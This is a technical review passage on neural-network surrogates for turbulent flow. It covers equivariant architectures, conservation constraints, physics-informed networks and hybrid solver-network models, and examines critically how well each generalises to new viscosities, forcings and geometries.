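Wang and colleagues ran the founding test of equivariant surrogates for turbulence. They took squares from a two-dimensional simulation of fluid heated from below and trained ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections) and U-Nets to forecast up to ten frames. They then made versions of these networks with one built-in symmetry each. For testing, they applied random transformations to the samples, adding a constant velocity, multiplying the velocities by a factor between 0 and 2, rotating the samples, or rescaling them by a factor between 0.2 and 2. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the paper's units, and "augmented" marks networks trained on extra, transformed copies of the data.

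| Change to test samples | Network | Ordinary | Augmented | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity added | ResNet | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Velocities multiplied | ResNet | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Rotation | U-Net | 2.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Rescaling | ResNet | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

On the original test samples, the equivariant ResNets had errors of 0.65 to 0.71, so built-in symmetry kept the error on transformed samples close to its original level. The networks for rotation and rescaling did slightly worse because they were only approximately equivariant. But the transformed samples were made with the same transformations that Wang and colleagues had built into the networks, so these results mostly confirm what equivariance already guarantees.

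Two of the tests are also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues added a constant velocity to every frame but, by their description, did not move the eddies. In a real flow the extra velocity would carry the eddies along, so a network that has learned convection correctly would do worse on this test. Doubling the velocities is a symmetry at fixed viscosity only if the grid cells become half as wide and the time steps a quarter as long. If the grid and time step stay the same, the Reynolds number doubles and eddies cross twice as many cells per step. A network with this symmetry would still move them by the old number of cells, which is half the correct distance.

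The ocean test is more convincing because it used untransformed data. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on currents from parts of the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific Oceans, then tested them on later dates and on a region of the South Pacific. All the equivariant networks had lower velocity errors than the ordinary ones. On later dates, building rotational symmetry into the U-Net lowered its energy spectrum error from 0.77 to 0.42, while U-Nets trained with data augmentation had errors between 0.78 and 0.85.

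Symmetry does not guarantee that a network will obey conservation laws. Wang and colleagues expected it to make these laws more likely to hold, citing Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws in physics. But the rule $N(\mathbf{u}) = 1.1\,\mathbf{u}$ is equivariant under every rotation and translation and still adds 21% to the energy at each step. Designs such as the one in *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) therefore impose conservation separately.

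### New orientations and new flows in a channel

McConkey and colleagues tested whether a network that handles new orientations also handles new flows, using turbulent flow between two flat walls. Near a wall, the eddies have a strongly preferred direction. In the middle of the channel they point in more directions, so the flow is closer to isotropic. The networks had to reconstruct a velocity field from a version four times coarser in each direction, which is easier than forecasting.

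McConkey and colleagues measured the response to a new orientation alone, which requires no new flow data. They rotated the input in the 24 ways that map a cube onto itself and compared each output with the original output rotated the same way. The equivariance error was 0.0034 for a network trained in the middle of the channel and 0.017 for one trained near the wall. Training on turbulence had taught the network part of the symmetry, because similar eddies occur in many orientations. More training data lowered the error further.

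They then tested new flow conditions. The table gives mean absolute errors, in thousandths of the average flow speed, for networks trained on 1,500 samples at a friction Reynolds number of 1,000 (based on the drag at the wall).

| Training region | Network | Same region | Same region, $Re$ 5.2 times higher | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Ordinary | 1.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Middle | Augmented | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
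| Middle | Equivariant | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Near wall | Ordinary | 5.7 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Near wall | Augmented | 5.7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Near wall | Equivariant | 5.5 | 13 | 1.8 |

The equivariant network did best or tied in every column with about a seventh of the weights. McConkey and colleagues conclude that new flows are hard partly because they contain rotated versions of familiar structures, and that exact symmetry helps more when conditions change. The first conclusion fits the results for networks trained in the middle and tested near the wall. The ordinary network had an error of 6.1, compared with 5.7 for one trained near the wall, while the equivariant network had an error of 5.5 wherever it was trained.

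The measured errors do not support the second conclusion. In the middle of the channel, the exactly equivariant network's error was 16% lower than the ordinary network's on familiar flow, but only 3% lower at the higher Reynolds number. The equivariant network's error at the higher Reynolds number was still four times its error on familiar flow. Some of that increase probably reflects a harder task, but removing the equivariance error almost entirely hardly changed the increase. The scaling derivation predicts this, since no rotation changes the Reynolds number.

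### When the data have a preferred direction

Built-in symmetry can also reduce accuracy. Rygiel and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer, AB-UPT, with a related equivariant model, AB-GATr, on steady air flow around cars and on blood flow in arteries. Every car in the dataset faces the same way, into the same wind. The arteries vary much more in shape, and those in one dataset of brain aneurysms (bulges in arteries) have no common orientation. The table gives the relative error in velocity, first on the original test data and then after randomly rotating the whole problem.

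| Dataset | Ordinary | Augmented | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1.3% → 147% | 2.4% → 2.4% | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Coronary arteries | 2.0% → 97% | 1.4% → 1.4% | 1.0% → 1.0% |
| Brain aneurysms | 25.5% → 26.1% | 13.0% → 13.0% | 10.9% → 10.9% |
| Abdominal aneurysms | 57.5% → 109% | 46.1% → 45.3% | 39.0% → 39.0% |

The ordinary network was the most accurate when the cars faced the usual way. It could learn that air always arrives from one end of the $x$-axis, while an equivariant network has to infer the wind direction from the shape of the car. Augmentation also raised the error from 1.3% to 2.4% without changing the architecture, so the loss of accuracy does not come only from differences between the two designs. Supplying the wind direction as an input vector should restore the missing information without breaking the symmetry, though Rygiel and colleagues did not test this.

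The ordinary network's advantage was fragile, since random rotations of up to 5 degrees raised its velocity error to 10.5%. Training on such rotations fixed this, but the error was then 8% on rotations of up to 15 degrees. An engineer can safely ignore the symmetry if every future car will face the same way. The rotated tests turn the wind along with the car, so they don't show how accurate any of the networks would be in a crosswind.

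The blood-flow results show that the amount of data doesn't by itself determine whether built-in symmetry beats augmentation. The brain-aneurysm dataset is large for this field, with about 8,500 training cases, and the equivariant network still had a lower error than the augmented one. Rygiel and colleagues conclude that built-in symmetry reliably beats augmentation on all their benchmarks, but their table shows that the augmented network had a slightly lower error for pressure on the cars (6.2% against 6.3%).

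### Building symmetry in, augmenting or averaging

Augmentation encourages a network to learn a symmetry but does not force it to. Wang and colleagues proved that a rotated sample changes an equivariant network's weights in the same way as the original, so such a network gains nothing from augmentation. An ordinary network has to use some of its weights and training time to learn the symmetry, which matters most when both are scarce.

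McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, made this comparison for closures in the same kind of channel. An equivariant network with 47,000 weights predicted the missing stress near the wall with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for an augmented network with 95,000. Above about 600,000 weights, the augmented network had the lower validation error. It was also faster for the same accuracy, though its software was better optimised. Agdestein and Sanderse likewise found that symmetry reduces the number of weights needed but does not lower the best achievable error.

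In this closure test, raising the Reynolds number about fivefold barely changed either network's correlation near the wall, because the researchers kept the distance from the wall, $y$, and the filter width the same in units of $\nu/u_\tau$. Here $u_\tau$ is a speed based on the friction at the wall. A distance in these units is itself a Reynolds number, $u_\tau y/\nu$. The channel's overall Reynolds number changed, but the closure operated at nearly the same local one, which scaling symmetry covers.

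A third option leaves training alone and averages a finished model over the symmetry group $G$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1} N(g\mathbf{u}).$$

Group averaging makes a model exactly equivariant, but averaging over the eight rotations and reflections of a square takes eight predictions per step. Foit, Hogg and Villar (2025), in *Group Averaging for Physics Applications*, applied it to published surrogates and reduced errors by up to 37%. In heated convection, the error summed over 15 steps fell from 4.25 to 3.80 with averaging over reflections, and to 3.66 with one random sideways shift per step, which takes no extra predictions.

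Averaging can make predictions worse if the training data lack the symmetry, because the model then receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) compares the expected errors for linear regression with $n$ samples, $d$ features and $d_0$ features that respect the symmetry. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ for ordinary training and $\sigma^2 d_0/(n-d_0-1)$ with augmentation. For $n=100$, $d=40$ and $d_0=10$, these are $0.68\sigma^2$ and $0.11\sigma^2$. Averaging after training gives at best $0.17\sigma^2$, and for asymmetric data it can be much worse than not averaging. Foit and colleagues found no improvement for a shear flow whose equations and boundaries were symmetric but whose starting states were not.

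## Conservation laws and equation residuals

Rotating or rescaling a flow does not change its Reynolds number, so information about a new viscosity must come from a source other than symmetry. Conservation laws and the governing equations are the obvious candidates, but each can help at a new setting only if it contains the quantity that changed.

### Which laws contain the setting

The residual of the momentum equation is what remains when its terms move to one side:

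$$\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{\partial\mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} + \frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p - \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{f}.$$

Suppose a surrogate keeps producing an exact solution $\mathbf{u}_0$ for the old viscosity $\nu_0$ and force $\mathbf{f}_0$, although the real values are now $\nu_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_1$. With the new values in the residual, nearly everything cancels and

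$$\mathcal{R}_1(\mathbf{u}_0) = (\nu_0-\nu_1)\nabla^2\mathbf{u}_0 + \mathbf{f}_0 - \mathbf{f}_1$$

is left, which is exactly the change in setting that the surrogate missed. The divergence of $\mathbf{u}_0$ is still zero, so a check of incompressibility would find nothing wrong.

| Law | Viscosity | Force | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero divergence | Absent | Absent | Holds with any walls |
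| Constant mass in a basin | Absent | Absent | Fails if fluid crosses the edge |
| Constant momentum in a periodic box | Absent | Only its average | Fails with walls, which exert friction |
| Energy budget | Present | Present | Inlets and moving walls add terms |
| Equation residual | Present | Present | Needs a separate check at the edge |

Whether mean momentum is conserved depends on the forcing. Averaging the momentum equation over a periodic box gives $d\langle\mathbf{u}\rangle/dt = \langle\mathbf{f}\rangle$. The sinusoidal forces in many benchmarks average to zero, so the mean velocity stays constant even if one of them is doubled. A uniform force does not average to zero, so a network built to hold the mean velocity constant would be wrong under that forcing.

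### Hard and soft constraints

In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, Huang and Greenberg (2025) impose conservation laws as hard constraints in the last layer. For two-dimensional incompressible flow, the network outputs a potential $a$ at the corners of the grid cells, and the velocity components change by

$$\Delta u = -\frac{\partial a}{\partial y}, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

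As an example, a cell of width 1 has $a$ values of 1 and 4 at the lower corners and 2 and 9 at the upper corners, from left to right. The velocity changes by −5 at the right face, −1 at the left, 7 at the top and 3 at the bottom, so the net outflow changes by $-5-(-1)+7-3=0$. Each corner value enters this sum twice with opposite signs, so the result is zero whatever the network outputs. In a periodic box, the velocity changes also average to zero, which keeps the momentum constant.

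For water in a closed basin, conserving mass means keeping the average surface height $\zeta$ constant. The last layer subtracts the mean of each update:

$$\zeta \;\mapsto\; \zeta + \Delta\zeta - \mathrm{mean}(\Delta\zeta).$$

If the raw update raises the surface by 1 mm on average, this step lowers it by 1 mm everywhere, including places far from the error. Huang and Greenberg point out that learning the flow between neighbouring cells would avoid these distant changes and make it easier to change the size of the domain after training.

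A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss, written as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{law}}$ in the survey by Wang and Yu. When the two terms conflict, the weight $\lambda$ sets the compromise between them. For example, if the data term is $(x-y)^2$ and the law term is $x^2$, the total loss is smallest at $x = y/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1$ leaves half of the violation in place. In turbulence, the terms can conflict when the training data are velocity fields averaged onto a coarse grid. These fields do not satisfy the original equations, which do not include the stress from the eddies removed by averaging, so a strong residual penalty would make the network fit correct data less well.

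TF-Net, a 2020 model that forecasts heated convection, does not impose a physical law but uses separate encoders for large and small eddies, an idea borrowed from turbulence models. Wang and Yu credit it with better accuracy and physical consistency. This separation is sensible at any viscosity, but it does not determine the viscosity or the size of the smallest eddies.

### Shallow water and decaying turbulence

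Huang and Greenberg tested conservation and symmetry separately and together, using networks of equal size. In their shallow-water problem, a square bump of water 10 cm high collapses into waves that reflect off the walls of a closed square basin 1,000 km wide and 100 m deep. They trained on 50 simulations of 50 hours each. The network predicts only the surface height, and a formula from the numerical solver then gives the velocities, so the model still uses part of the solver.

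The turbulence problem is unforced, decaying two-dimensional flow in a periodic box, with a viscosity of 0.001. The solver used a 576 × 576 grid, and the networks, with about 100,000 weights, used a 48 × 48 version. The table gives normalised root-mean-square errors for U-Nets. "Symmetry" means rotations and reflections, and "conservation" means conserving mass in the basin, and mass and momentum in the turbulence. "Diverged" means that at least one forecast went to infinity.

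| Built-in constraints | Basin, 1 hour | Basin, 25 hours | Turbulence, 36 s | Turbulence, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | Diverged | 1.56 | 3.32 |
| Conservation | 0.10 | Diverged | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| Symmetry | 0.045 | Diverged | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| Both | 0.032 | 0.14 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

Symmetry helped more than conservation, and combining them gave the best result in every column. In the basin, only the combination gave a usable forecast after 25 hours. The error of a network with rotation symmetry and mass conservation but no reflection symmetry also stayed finite, but it reached 1,743 because the waves had grown more than a thousandfold. Mass conservation allows this growth because it fixes only the average, not the size of the waves around it.

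The turbulence scores are harder to interpret. If they are normalised by the size of the true field, as is usual, a prediction of no motion scores about 1. Every network in the table scored above 1 by 36 seconds, so these columns mostly measure how much too large the predictions had become. The energy spectra are better evidence. The network with both constraints matched the true spectra most closely, especially for the smallest eddies, even after its forecasts had lost all correlation with the true flow.

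Push-forward training lowered the fully constrained network's error at 60 seconds from 1.20 to 1.06. Huang and Greenberg write that it also improved the unconstrained network, but in their table that network's error rises from 3.32 to 12.03.

They then changed the starting states. In the basin, they tried rectangular bumps, pairs of bumps and overlapping bumps that form an L. For turbulence, they moved the peak wavenumber of the starting field from 10 to 8, which makes the first eddies 25% larger. The fully constrained networks again came closest to the solver and also did better on runs longer than the training data.

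In a last test, the networks were trained on real ocean currents from three regions and forecast those in a fourth. Twelve hours ahead, the fully constrained network's forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with the real currents, compared with 0.31 for the earlier rotation-equivariant U-Net of Wang, Walters and Yu and 0.01 for an ordinary U-Net. At 120 hours, the constrained network's correlation had fallen to 0.11. It did best even though its built-in laws are only approximately true there, since wind pushes on the water and currents cross the edges of each region.

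This is good evidence that conservation and symmetry make a surrogate steadier and less sensitive to its starting state, but it doesn't show whether they help when the viscosity or force changes. The turbulence network takes neither as input, so for a given starting field it returns the same forecast whatever their values, and that forecast always conserves mass and momentum.

### Solving the equations with a network

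A physics-informed neural network (PINN) uses the residual, which does contain the setting. The network takes a position and a time and returns the velocity and pressure there. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{ic}\mathcal{L}_{ic} + \lambda_{bc}\mathcal{L}_{bc} + \lambda_{r}\|\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{u}_\theta)\|^2,$$

where the first two terms measure errors in the starting state and at the boundary, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Software differentiates the network exactly, so the residual requires no grid and no simulated flow.

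The trained weights describe only the flow they were trained on, so halving the viscosity means changing $\nu$ in $\mathcal{R}$ and minimising again. This needs no data from the new setting, but it amounts to solving the equations again with an optimiser instead of a time-stepping scheme.

PINNs long failed on turbulence, but in *Simulating Three-dimensional Turbulence with Physics-informed Neural Networks*, Wang, Sankaran and colleagues (2025) got them to work on three standard flows. For two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow at a Reynolds number of a million, the predicted vorticity and energy spectrum closely matched a simulation on a 2048 × 2048 grid. For the three-dimensional Taylor–Green vortex, a smooth pattern of vortices that breaks down into turbulence, the PINN at $Re = 1600$ was about as accurate as a high-order finite-difference solver on a 256 × 256 × 256 grid. In a turbulent channel,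 the mean flow and stresses agreed well with DNS, although the energy was slightly low across the spectrum.

These are real solutions of the equations, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they take far longer to compute than with a conventional solver. The researchers split time into short windows and trained a network for each, starting from the previous window's weights. Training one window on a single H200 graphics processor took 3 hours for Kolmogorov flow and 7.45 hours for the Taylor–Green vortex. At the window lengths they give, the totals are roughly 150 and 600 hours, respectively. Every new viscosity, force or starting field would require another run. The channel calculation also began from a snapshot of an already turbulent simulation, so a new Reynolds number would first require a new snapshot.

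*NeuralFlowNet* (Samarasinghe and De la Fuente, 2026) reports accurate solutions for steady flows from low to high Reynolds numbers, again without flow data.

PINNs are more naturally suited to cases where a few measurements from the new setting exist. *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) reconstructs the whole flow around a stalled airfoil, including the surface pressure, from sparse flow measurements. The averaged equations alone do not determine the turbulent stress, so either the measurements or a closure must supply it. The paper cites earlier work on periodic hills at $Re = 5600$ in which adding a conventional turbulence model to a PINN improved the prediction, particularly near the wall and where the flow separates.

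### Why training stalls

Spectral bias, the slow learning of fine structure, is only part of the trouble, because the residual also changes how much each scale counts. For a linear equation $\mathcal{L}u=f$ that multiplies each wave by $\sigma(k)$, Duraisamy writes the loss as

$$\|\mathcal{L}u_\theta-f\|^2 = \sum_k |\sigma(k)|^2\,|\hat{u}_\theta(k)-\hat{u}(k)|^2.$$

In steady diffusion, $\sigma(k)=\nu k^2$. A 10% error in the wave with $k=1$ adds as much to the loss as a 0.001% error in an equally strong wave with $k=100$, so the residual can be tiny even when the largest structure in the solution is badly wrong.

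The same weights also affect how fast the network learns each wave. In the wide-network approximation, the error in each wave shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda_k|\sigma(k)|^2$, where $\lambda_k$ falls as $k^{-2}$. For diffusion the rate grows as $k^2$, so plain gradient descent needs 10,000 times as many steps for $k=1$ as for $k=100$. A larger step size would make the fine waves overshoot. Other equations have different slow waves. Whenever the physics puts heavy weight on scales that the network learns slowly, Duraisamy describes the same outcome, in which training levels off with a small residual but a large error in one band of wavenumbers.

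In time-dependent problems, a wrong solution can also have zero residual. For the single Fourier mode from earlier, $u'=-u+1$ starting at $u=0$, the constant $u=1$ has zero residual at all times and violates only the starting value. Wang and colleagues explain that PINNs often reduce the residual at late times before they get the early flow right, so they fit the continuation of the wrong flow. To correct this, Wang and colleagues multiply the residual at time $t$ by a weight that stays near zero until the residuals at earlier times are small.

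Chaos then amplifies any remaining error, as it does in a rollout. Short time windows make each optimisation easier, but errors at the end of one window carry into the next.

Wang and colleagues also had to rebalance the loss terms during training and use an optimiser that handles conflicting gradients. For the Taylor–Green vortex, they trained a second network on the residual left by the first. This helped only when that residual was already below about $10^{-8}$, a level they could not reach for Kolmogorov or channel flow.

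*Physics informed wavelet Fourier representation for multiscale fluid dynamics* (2026) gives a milder example, the two-dimensional Taylor–Green vortex at $Re = 1000$, which decays without becoming turbulent. Three kinds of physics-informed network reduced their training loss, but their errors against the true solution became increasingly different from one another.

### Neural operators trained on the residual

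A physics-informed neural operator does not need a new optimisation for each starting field. It maps a whole flow field to later ones, like an ordinary surrogate, but its training loss is the equation residual of its own predictions. In *Physics-Informed Transformer operator for the prediction of three-dimensional turbulence*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such operators on 5,000 starting fields, with no later frames as targets. They used the LES equations on a 32 × 32 × 32 grid with the Smagorinsky model, a standard closure that treats the eddies too small for the grid as extra viscosity.

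The three networks were a Fourier neural operator, a transformer and a smaller transformer that reuses one layer. The table gives each network's lowest residual loss in training and lowest test loss for decaying turbulence that began from either a developed flow or random fields.

| Network | Developed flow, residual | Developed flow, test | Random fields, residual | Random fields, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
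| Fourier neural operator | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| Transformer | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.167 | 0.086 |
| Transformer, shared layer | 0.075 | 0.051 | 0.186 | 0.085 |

For the developed flow, the network with the worst residual also had the worst test loss. With random fields, the Fourier neural operator had by far the lowest residual but the highest test loss. Its forecasts became unstable after about one turnover time, while both transformers stayed accurate for five. The lowest residuals and test losses may come from different moments in training, and the test losses differ by only 8%. The instability is clear, however, so a low residual over ten training steps did not guarantee a stable long rollout.

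Guo and colleagues then trained the networks again for a flow with continuous forcing. After each step, the forcing resets the energy of the largest eddies to a fixed value, and they built this operation into the loss. The transformer reproduced the energy spectrum. The other two networks predicted too little energy at all but the largest scales, even though their loss contained the correct forcing. This time there was a sign of trouble during training, since the Fourier neural operator's loss stuck at a high value.

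Retraining for a new setting needs no simulated trajectories, but it takes time. The transformer needed 0.18 seconds per pass through its training data, so the 20,000 passes in its learning-rate schedule would take about an hour. A conventional LES run took 66 seconds and a trained transformer 1.6, so retraining saves time overall only after about 55 runs at the new setting. The comparison is rough because the LES ran on CPUs and the networks on a GPU.

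The closure is a more basic limitation. Guo and colleagues had the network learn the Smagorinsky coefficient from one extra set of flow data. It learned 0.097 from an LES that used a coefficient of 0.1, but 0.187 from filtered DNS of the same flow. The stress grows as the square of the coefficient, so at the same strain the DNS value implies 3.5 times the stress of the standard 0.1. For random starting fields, the DNS value was 0.156. A residual on a coarse grid is therefore only as correct as its closure, and a suitable closure at a new Reynolds number may again require new data.

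### What a satisfied constraint certifies

The energy budget is easier to compute than the full residual and still contains the viscosity and the force. In a steadily driven periodic box without drag, the power input $P$ equals the dissipation:

$$P = \nu G, \qquad G = \langle|\nabla\mathbf{u}|^2\rangle,$$

where $G$ is the mean squared velocity gradient. Let $P = 1$ and $\nu = 0.01$, so that $G = 100$. If the viscosity halves to 0.005 and the power stays the same, $G$ must double to 200. A surrogate that keeps its old statistics still has $G = 100$ and dissipates 0.5, only half the input. In a real fluid the other half would make the flow speed up, but the surrogate's energy stays constant, so its budget does not close. Meanwhile its divergence is zero and its momentum is constant, and the old energy spectrum looks entirely realistic.

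A new force also changes the energy budget. If the force grows by half but the surrogate keeps producing the old flow, the input $\langle\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{u}\rangle$ rises from 1 to 1.5 while dissipation stays at 1, leaving a third of the input unaccounted for.

A balanced budget is much weaker evidence than an unbalanced one, because an incorrect flow can also balance the budget. Multiplying every velocity in the old flow by $\sqrt{2}$ doubles $G$ to the required 200 at the same power. But it also doubles the kinetic energy and adds no smaller eddies, whereas a real turbulent flow would keep roughly its old large eddies and add finer ones. Spurious noise at the grid scale could also balance the budget.

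Even a zero residual leaves room for the wrong flow. In Kolmogorov flow, a force $F\sin ky$ along $x$ has the exact steady solution

$$u = \frac{F}{\nu k^2}\sin ky, \qquad v = 0,$$

at every Reynolds number. Its residual is zero everywhere and its energy budget balances. With the values that Wang and colleagues used ($F = 0.1$, $k = 4\pi$, $\nu = 10^{-6}$), its peak speed would be about 630, hundreds of times faster than the turbulent flow. At high Reynolds numbers this solution is unstable, so the smallest disturbance destroys it. A known starting state rules it out in a time-dependent calculation. A steady calculation has no starting state, and a network could settle on a solution that the real flow would never stay near.

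A small equation residual, together with the correct boundary values and starting state, is strong evidence that a short forecast at the new setting is accurate. For long-run statistics, a small residual shows that the predicted flow nearly obeys the right equations, but the flow must also be one that actually occurs in turbulence. Incompressibility alone is almost no evidence of accuracy in either case, and enforcing it barely delayed the failure of Dai and colleagues' surrogate.

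### Warnings without a reference simulation

Users of a surrogate at a new setting usually have no true solution to compare with. If they know the new viscosity and force, they can still compute the residual or the energy budget from the predictions, even if the network receives neither as an input.

However, these checks are likely to flag accurate predictions as errors. Many surrogates take time steps too long to estimate the time derivative accurately. For example, in the benchmark of Li and colleagues at $\nu = 10^{-3}$, viscosity reduces a wave with eight wavelengths across the box to 8% of its amplitude between frames. If the wave only decays, estimating the derivative from the difference between two exact frames leaves a residual 64% as large as the viscous term. A coarse grid can also cause false alarms, because even a perfect coarse prediction would fail the energy budget unless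 a closure accounted for the dissipation in the eddies the grid doesn't resolve.

One can reduce this problem by computing the same residual on solver data from the training setting and looking for values well above that baseline. But the baseline changes at a new setting. Lower viscosity, for instance, produces finer and faster eddies, for which the same grid and time step are less accurate, so even exact data would have a larger residual. The check is therefore most useful for catching gross failures, such as the missing half of the dissipation in the example.

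Uncertainty estimates seem like a simpler alternative, because they come with the forecast and need no equations. A common method is to train several networks from different random weights and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. Rowan's ten networks disagreed outside their training region, as did the copies that Stachenfeld and colleagues ran in wider boxes.

The single Fourier mode shows when this method fails. If the force is not an input to the networks, they all learn the same two constants, so when the force doubles, their predictions are all wrong by the same amount and still agree. If the force is an input, as in the rule $u\mapsto au+bf+c$, the random starting weights determine how each network splits the constant part of the update between $b$ and $c$. Doubling $f$ then makes their predictions differ, which is a useful warning.

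A turbulence surrogate's estimated uncertainty can respond to a new viscosity or force only if that quantity is an input or leaves visible traces in the frames the network receives. Statistical calibration does not remove this problem, because it measures errors on cases from the old setting and assumes that new cases resemble them. That assumption failed for the Burgers operator, whose certificate was useless at both new viscosities. Few tests have measured how reliably ensemble disagreement or a residual threshold would catch such failures in turbulence at a new viscosity.

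## Keeping a numerical solver and learning only part of it

A residual penalty uses the viscosity and the force during training, and a residual check uses them after the forecast. A numerical solver uses them at every step of the forecast. If a network only corrects the solver's errors, a new wall, force or viscosity affects the prediction directly, without retraining.

### Why a small learned part should extrapolate better

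The single Fourier mode shows how much this can help. With $r = f = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, the simplest numerical method (Euler's) gives

$$u \;\mapsto\; u + \Delta t\,(-ru + f) = 0.9u + 0.1.$$

The exact step is $0.9048u + 0.0952$, so a network trained to correct the solver at this setting would learn the difference between that and the solver's step, $0.0048(u-1)$. If the force then doubles, the solver receives the new force, but the network keeps adding its old correction. Together they settle at 2.05, 2.5% above the correct value of 2. Halving $r$ instead gives 2.11, about 5% too high. The surrogate that stored the two constants stayed at 1 in both cases.

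The old correction is as outdated as the surrogate's constants, but it makes up a much smaller part of each step. Here the network still makes the long-run answer slightly worse, because Euler's method alone would settle at exactly 2.

The learned part can also be local, because the solver computes the pressure, which links distant points instantly in incompressible flow. The network then handles only patterns a few grid cells wide, which may have appeared in training even if the whole flow did not. This helped the closures that transferred between blunt bodies, but Subel and colleagues' closures still failed under new forcing because the relation between large and small eddies had changed.

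### One time step of learned interpolation

Kochkov and colleagues applied this idea to convection, the term that suffers most on a coarse grid. To calculate how much momentum crosses each face of a grid cell, a solver has to estimate the velocity there from nearby values. Standard interpolation formulas assume that velocity varies smoothly between grid points, which is wrong when eddies are about as small as the cells. In learned interpolation, a network chooses the formula separately at each place. One time step works as follows:

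1. A convolutional network receives the current velocity field and outputs 120 numbers per cell, 15 for each of eight interpolations.
2. A fixed linear formula converts each set of 15 numbers into 16 weights that add up to one.
3. The solver uses these weights to average the velocities in a 4 × 4 patch, and from the results calculates the momentum crossing each face.
4. It adds up the momentum entering and leaving each cell, then adds the viscous term and the force from their known formulas.
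5. It solves for the pressure and corrects the velocity so that the flow stays incompressible.

The weights add up to one, so the method interpolates a uniform velocity exactly. Momentum that leaves one cell enters its neighbour, so convection conserves momentum whatever weights the network outputs. The network does not take $\nu$ or $\mathbf{f}$ as input, because the solver handles both in step 4.

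Kochkov and colleagues trained the network inside the solver. They ran the combined model for 32 steps on a 64 × 64 grid, compared the result with a 2048 × 2048 simulation sampled onto the same grid, and passed gradients back through all the solver's calculations. This required an automatically differentiable solver, so they wrote a new one.

They also tested a simpler hybrid called learned correction, which takes an ordinary coarse step and then adds a network's output to the velocity. It matched a conventional solver on a grid about eight times finer in each direction, compared with ten times for learned interpolation.

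### Larger boxes, decaying flow and a higher Reynolds number

Kochkov and colleagues trained their learned interpolation model on Kolmogorov flow at $Re = 1000$. The model was just as accurate when the box was twice as wide. This test was easier than the wider-box test that Stachenfeld and colleagues' networks failed, because the forcing stayed the same and the flow was no more complex. On decaying, unforced flow, the model matched a conventional solver on a grid about seven times finer.

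Kochkov and colleagues ran the same tests on two kinds of pure network, training nine copies of each model from different random weights. The pure networks predicted the fluid's acceleration, and the program then added the force explicitly, so they too received the correct force in the decaying flow. Their results still varied widely between copies, and their long-run statistics and stability were much less consistent than the hybrids'. Supplying the force was therefore not enough, and the solver's treatment of convection and pressure probably mattered as well.

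For the test at $Re = 4000$, Kochkov and colleagues also halved the grid spacing. They argued that the smallest eddies in turbulence look alike at every Reynolds number once scaled to the same size. In two dimensions, the width of these eddies falls as $Re^{-1/2}$, so a fourfold rise in $Re$ halves it. Halving the cell width as well leaves about as much unresolved structure in each cell as before. With this change, the network trained at $Re = 1000$ again matched a solver on a grid seven times finer, and its energy spectrum was accurate.

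A local Reynolds number makes the argument more precise. Viscosity acts across a cell of width $h$ in a time $h^2/\nu$, and a flow with typical velocity gradient $S$ distorts the cell in a time $1/S$. The ratio of these times, $h^2S/\nu$, is the local Reynolds number. In two dimensions $S$ hardly changes with viscosity, so halving $h$ while $\nu$ falls to a quarter keeps this ratio nearly the same, even though the overall Reynolds number rises fourfold. The network therefore worked at nearly the same local Reynolds number as before.

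This limits what we can conclude from the test. A higher Reynolds number requires a finer grid and therefore a shorter time step, so the run at $Re = 4000$ needs about eight times as much computing for the same simulated time. In three dimensions, the same rise in $Re$ would require 64 times as much, as in DNS. The hybrid keeps its advantage over a conventional solver, but its computation grows just as steeply with $Re$.

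The small eddies also have to be universal. That is a reasonable approximation far from walls and well below the forcing scale, but the eddies in the thin layer next to a wall aren't smaller copies of those in the interior.

### Three closures, one error

On a fixed grid, lowering the viscosity adds eddies that the grid cannot hold, and a closure has to account for more of the flow. Agdestein and Sanderse studied this case in three-dimensional turbulence in a periodic box. They filtered simulations on an 810 × 810 × 810 grid down to 128 × 128 × 128 and trained three closures to predict the missing stress:

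- an ordinary network with no built-in rotation symmetry;
- a network that is exactly equivariant under the 48 rotations and reflections of a cube;
- a tensor-basis network, which writes the stress as a sum of seven matrices built from the strain and rotation of the flow, and learns only their coefficients.

All three receive the filtered velocity gradient $\nabla\overline{\mathbf{u}}$ at a single point and have the form

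$$\boldsymbol{\tau} \approx \Delta^2|\nabla\overline{\mathbf{u}}|^2\; m\!\left(\frac{\nabla\overline{\mathbf{u}}}{|\nabla\overline{\mathbf{u}}|}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the filter width and $m$ the network. Dividing by the gradient's magnitude leaves only its pattern as input, and the factor in front restores the correct size and units.

With about 3,000 weights each, the closures had relative stress errors of 0.448, 0.449 and 0.441, in the order listed. The two equivariant designs were about that accurate with only 120 weights, while the ordinary network needed 25 times as many. At its smallest sizes, the ordinary network was less accurate than Clark's model, a classical formula with no trained weights and an error of 0.466.

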